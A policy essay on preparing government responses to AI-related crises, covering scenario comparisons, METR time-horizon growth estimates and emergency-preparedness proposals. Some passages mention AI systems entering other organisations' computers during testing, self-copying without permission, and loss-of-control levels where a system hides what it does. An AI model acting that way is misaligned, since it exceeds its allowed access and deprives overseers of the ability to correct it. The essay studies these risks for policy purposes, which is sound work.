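If an enemy used AI to attack the power grid, most people would blame the enemy and see the AI model as just another weapon. The AI's role might also be hard to establish. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming part of the core functioning of American infrastructure faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks. If the grid's operators were also using AI, investigators would have to work out whether the attackers' system had succeeded or the operators' own had failed.

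This attack meets every part of Mueller's definition of an event that causes a rally. The opposition would probably support the president at first, and Congress would approve large sums of money. Besley and Persson's model also predicts investment, since both parties would expect to need defence in future. But the money would go mainly to the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and the protection of infrastructure.

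The Colonial Pipeline attack of 2021 is a small-scale precedent. Criminals locked Colonial's business computers, and the company shut down a pipeline that supplied fuel to much of the southeastern United States. Within three weeks the Transportation Security Administration, which had relied on voluntary guidelines, issued its first compulsory cybersecurity rules for pipelines. The rules applied to pipeline owners, the potential victims, because the agency could not regulate the criminals.

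The government would have more expertise after this attack than after the rail accident. CISA is short of staff and FEMA would be busy with the victims, but the National Security Agency employs many specialists in cyberattacks. However, the agency's task would be to win the conflict, and it would want the best available models for that. Anyone who proposed slowing AI down would have to explain why doing so would not help the enemy.

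This kind of shock would therefore probably speed up AI development, but it could also leave the government better able to restrain it. In 1916 Congress gave the president power to place compulsory orders with factories, and a similar law could put officials inside AI companies. If they stayed after the war, they would know much more about unreleased models than regulators do now, and the government could stop a dangerous one sooner. But they would answer to the president or the armed forces, who might not want to stop it.

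### A financial crash led by AI companies

In the third case, an AI company that has borrowed heavily to build data centres cannot repay its bonds. Lenders stop financing the industry, AI shares lose two-thirds of their value, and the unemployment rate rises by three percentage points.

The public would blame AI companies for reckless borrowing and exaggerated promises rather than for unsafe models. Many people might conclude that AI was less capable than its makers had claimed and therefore less dangerous. The crash would also divide the country, because Congress would have to decide which companies and lenders to rescue at taxpayers' expense. Officials at the Treasury and the Federal Reserve would have rescue plans and financial rules ready, but these would have little to do with AI safety.

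Development would probably slow anyway for lack of money. That would give regulators more time, but they might also have less money. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, had deep cuts after a banking crisis unrelated to its work.

In a crash, AI companies would lay off engineers whom the government normally cannot afford, which would be one advantage for AI oversight. CAISI could hire them if Congress had approved a reserve fund for it before the crash. Otherwise, a hiring freeze would probably keep CAISI from hiring just when candidates were easiest to find.

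The government might also prevent the slowdown by rescuing the companies. If it took shares in return, it would profit from the companies it regulated, as the Minerals Management Service did from offshore oil. But companies that need a loan can't easily refuse conditions, which could include inspection of their models.

| | Rail accident | Attack on the grid | Financial crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution to AI | Clear once investigators have the logs | Weak, because most people blame the enemy | Clear, but for bad finances |
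| Political unity | Moderate | High at first | Low |
| Ready proposals | Several bills, all needing changes | Cyber defence and military AI | Rescues and financial rules |
| Spare expertise | Plenty on railways, little on AI | Mostly in intelligence agencies | Plenty in finance, and AI engineers looking for work |
| Likely effect on AI | Limited restraint | Faster development | Slower development, unless the government rescues the companies |

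These judgements rest on a few precedents, and changing a detail could reverse them. If the hackers in the second case had stolen their model from an American company, the public would blame the company too, and Congress might impose strict security rules on AI laboratories during the conflict.

### How fast regulators would have to move

Unlike Elixir Sulfanilamide, AI would become more powerful while Congress debated it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much faster than a person would.

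Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The growth over *t* months is then:

growth = 2^(t ÷ 3.6)

Three years contain ten doublings, so time horizons would grow 1,024-fold. The table applies the same rate to the time that earlier regulators needed:

| Step | Time taken | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
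|---|---|---|---|
| Congress passes the drug law after the elixir deaths | 8 months | 2.2 | 5-fold |
| Japan opens its new nuclear regulator | 18 months | 5 | 32-fold |
| Britain trains a workplace safety inspector | At least 24 months | 6.7 | 100-fold |
| The United States creates an aviation agency after the Grand Canyon collision | 26 months | 7.2 | 150-fold |
| Japan issues new reactor standards | 28 months | 7.8 | 220-fold |
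| The United States finishes its main rule on offshore well control | 6 years | 20 | 1,000,000-fold |

The last row shows how quickly such a calculation becomes meaningless. The three-year figure also has problems. According to Kinniment and colleagues, the best public models reached task lengths of up to 27 hours in November 2026. A thousandfold increase would be about 27,000 hours, or nearly 14 years of full-time work for one person. METR could not measure how long such a task takes by paying people to do it.

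A thousandfold longer time horizon also does not mean a thousand times more ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks to estimate how much harder AI finds tasks that take people longer. Tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI, so a model's horizon could rise from 3 minutes to 30 with little improvement in ability. Another tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to 5 hours, required much more improvement.

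METR's older tasks were mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Progress is harder to see elsewhere. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. An extrapolation for September 2026 implied that the best models would complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. The companies' data on their own work implied task lengths of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

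The doubling time is more robust than the individual horizons. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated it in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, using more realistic uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and it changed by less than 10% each time. Even a 10% change matters over three years, since growth would be about 550-fold if the doubling time were that much longer and about 2,200-fold if it were that much shorter.

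Past growth also may not continue. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, when companies could no longer increase one kind of training as quickly. The slowdown had not appeared by November, since doubling every 3.6 months still amounts to tenfold growth a year. If horizons doubled every seven months, as METR previously estimated, they would grow 35-fold in three years.

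Forecasters have also found it hard to read the trend as it happens. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted that the best models would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called this forecast much too cautious because a new model had already reached about 12 hours, though that estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. By November the best public model was at 27 hours on a harder set of tasks, so the January forecast no longer looked bad.

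Progress could also speed up. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports a METR estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. A regulator that depended on published reports could not check such estimates properly either.

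Even with the slower seven-month doubling time, horizons would grow 16-fold in the 28 months Japan took to issue its reactor standards. A rule written around the models that caused a disaster could be out of date before it took effect. A regulator would do better with a general power to inspect and stop models, and with staff who could decide when to use it.

Regulators may have more time than this, because organisations take years to adopt a new technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the use of AI in safety-critical fields lags decades behind its invention. A hospital will not let a new model control its equipment just because the model did well on a test. This is a good reason to expect slow change in medicine or air traffic control. It is less reassuring about accidents during testing, since in 2026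 several models entered other organisations' computers before anyone had adopted them for that work.

### Preparing the response in advance

Governments can shorten the delay by doing some of the work before a disaster. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, provide one of the more detailed plans, which first appeared in 2025 as *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area to monitor. Chinese law divides an emergency into four phases, and the plan proposes measures for each:

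- **Prevention.** Each company commits in advance to particular safeguards if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Companies and officials also set up a direct channel for reporting incidents.
- **Monitoring.** Companies and outside evaluators test models regularly, and data centres watch for AI systems that copy themselves without permission.
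- **Response.** Companies cut off access to the dangerous model and can call on outside experts whom someone has already vetted.
- **Recovery.** Investigators look for causes without trying to punish anyone, and staff practise with simulations of past incidents.

Vetting experts in advance could save weeks after the rail accident, when the government would need people who understood the model but didn't work for its developer. The plan covers the emergency itself in less detail. Zhang and colleagues compare their approach more to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, than to fire escapes. Companies may also withdraw their commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, which Zhang and colleagues cite as a reason to put such commitments into law.

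Officials also need to know when an emergency has begun. *Q&A* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, describes five levels of severity for a loss of control over AI. At level three the signs are serious but people can still correct the problem. At level four they may be losing that ability, perhaps because the system is hiding what it does. A law could allow inspectors into a company at level three, before anyone had died. But much of the evidence would be on the company's computers, so the company could delay the decision that level three had been reached unless the law also required it to keep its logs and hand them over.

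#### Reserve staff

A reserve of specialists would deal with the shortage of expertise more cheaply than permanent staff. If CAISSI paid 100 university researchers and engineers to train and take part in exercises for four weeks a year, it would spend about $2.7 million, based on IFP's estimate of $350,000 per specialist for a full year. That is less than a fifth of the centre's 2026 budget. Many of the best people work for AI companies, so the centre would need rules to stop them from investigating their employers.

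A reserve also has to keep practising, which FEMA's national response teams had stopped doing before Hurricane Katrina. An annual exercise based on something like the rail accident would show whether the specialists could get into the developer's systems and whether anyone knew how to read the logs. Officials could also use it to settle the decisions that the Hurricane Pam plan left open.

#### Draft laws

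Several AI bills are ready, but a disaster may not match any of them. Legislators could prepare a short bill for each main type of disaster, such as a testing accident or the theft of a model. Each could be narrow enough to answer Romano's complaint that Congress uses a crisis to pass old proposals written for other purposes.

The grid attack needs different preparation, because few people would listen to a new argument for restraint during a war. Supporters could instead draft safeguards to attach to the emergency powers Congress would grant anyway, such as an independent inspector inside each AI company and a duty to tell a congressional committee about dangerous models. An order like the one that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026 would also be easier to defend if a law already specified the grounds for it and a way to appeal.

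A law's effective date deserves as much attention as its contents. California's reporting law took effect about three months after the governor signed it in September 2025. New York's governor signed a similar law that December, but it does not take effect until January 2027. At the November doubling time, time horizons would grow about tenfold during that delay of roughly a year.

#### Expiry dates

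Rapid change in AI strengthens Romano's case for expiry dates, because a rule about a particular kind of model may soon be useless. Coffee's objection still applies, since AI companies will have plenty of lobbyists when the renewal vote comes.

A law could address both by setting different rules for how long each part lasts. The duty to report incidents and the budget for inspectors would have no expiry date, because an agency cannot recruit experts for jobs that may disappear in three years. The regulator would review technical limits every year, and the old limits would stay in force until it replaced them. Powers to close a company or seize its computers would lapse after a few months unless the legislature voted to keep them, much as Denmark's first pandemic powers were due to lapse after a year.
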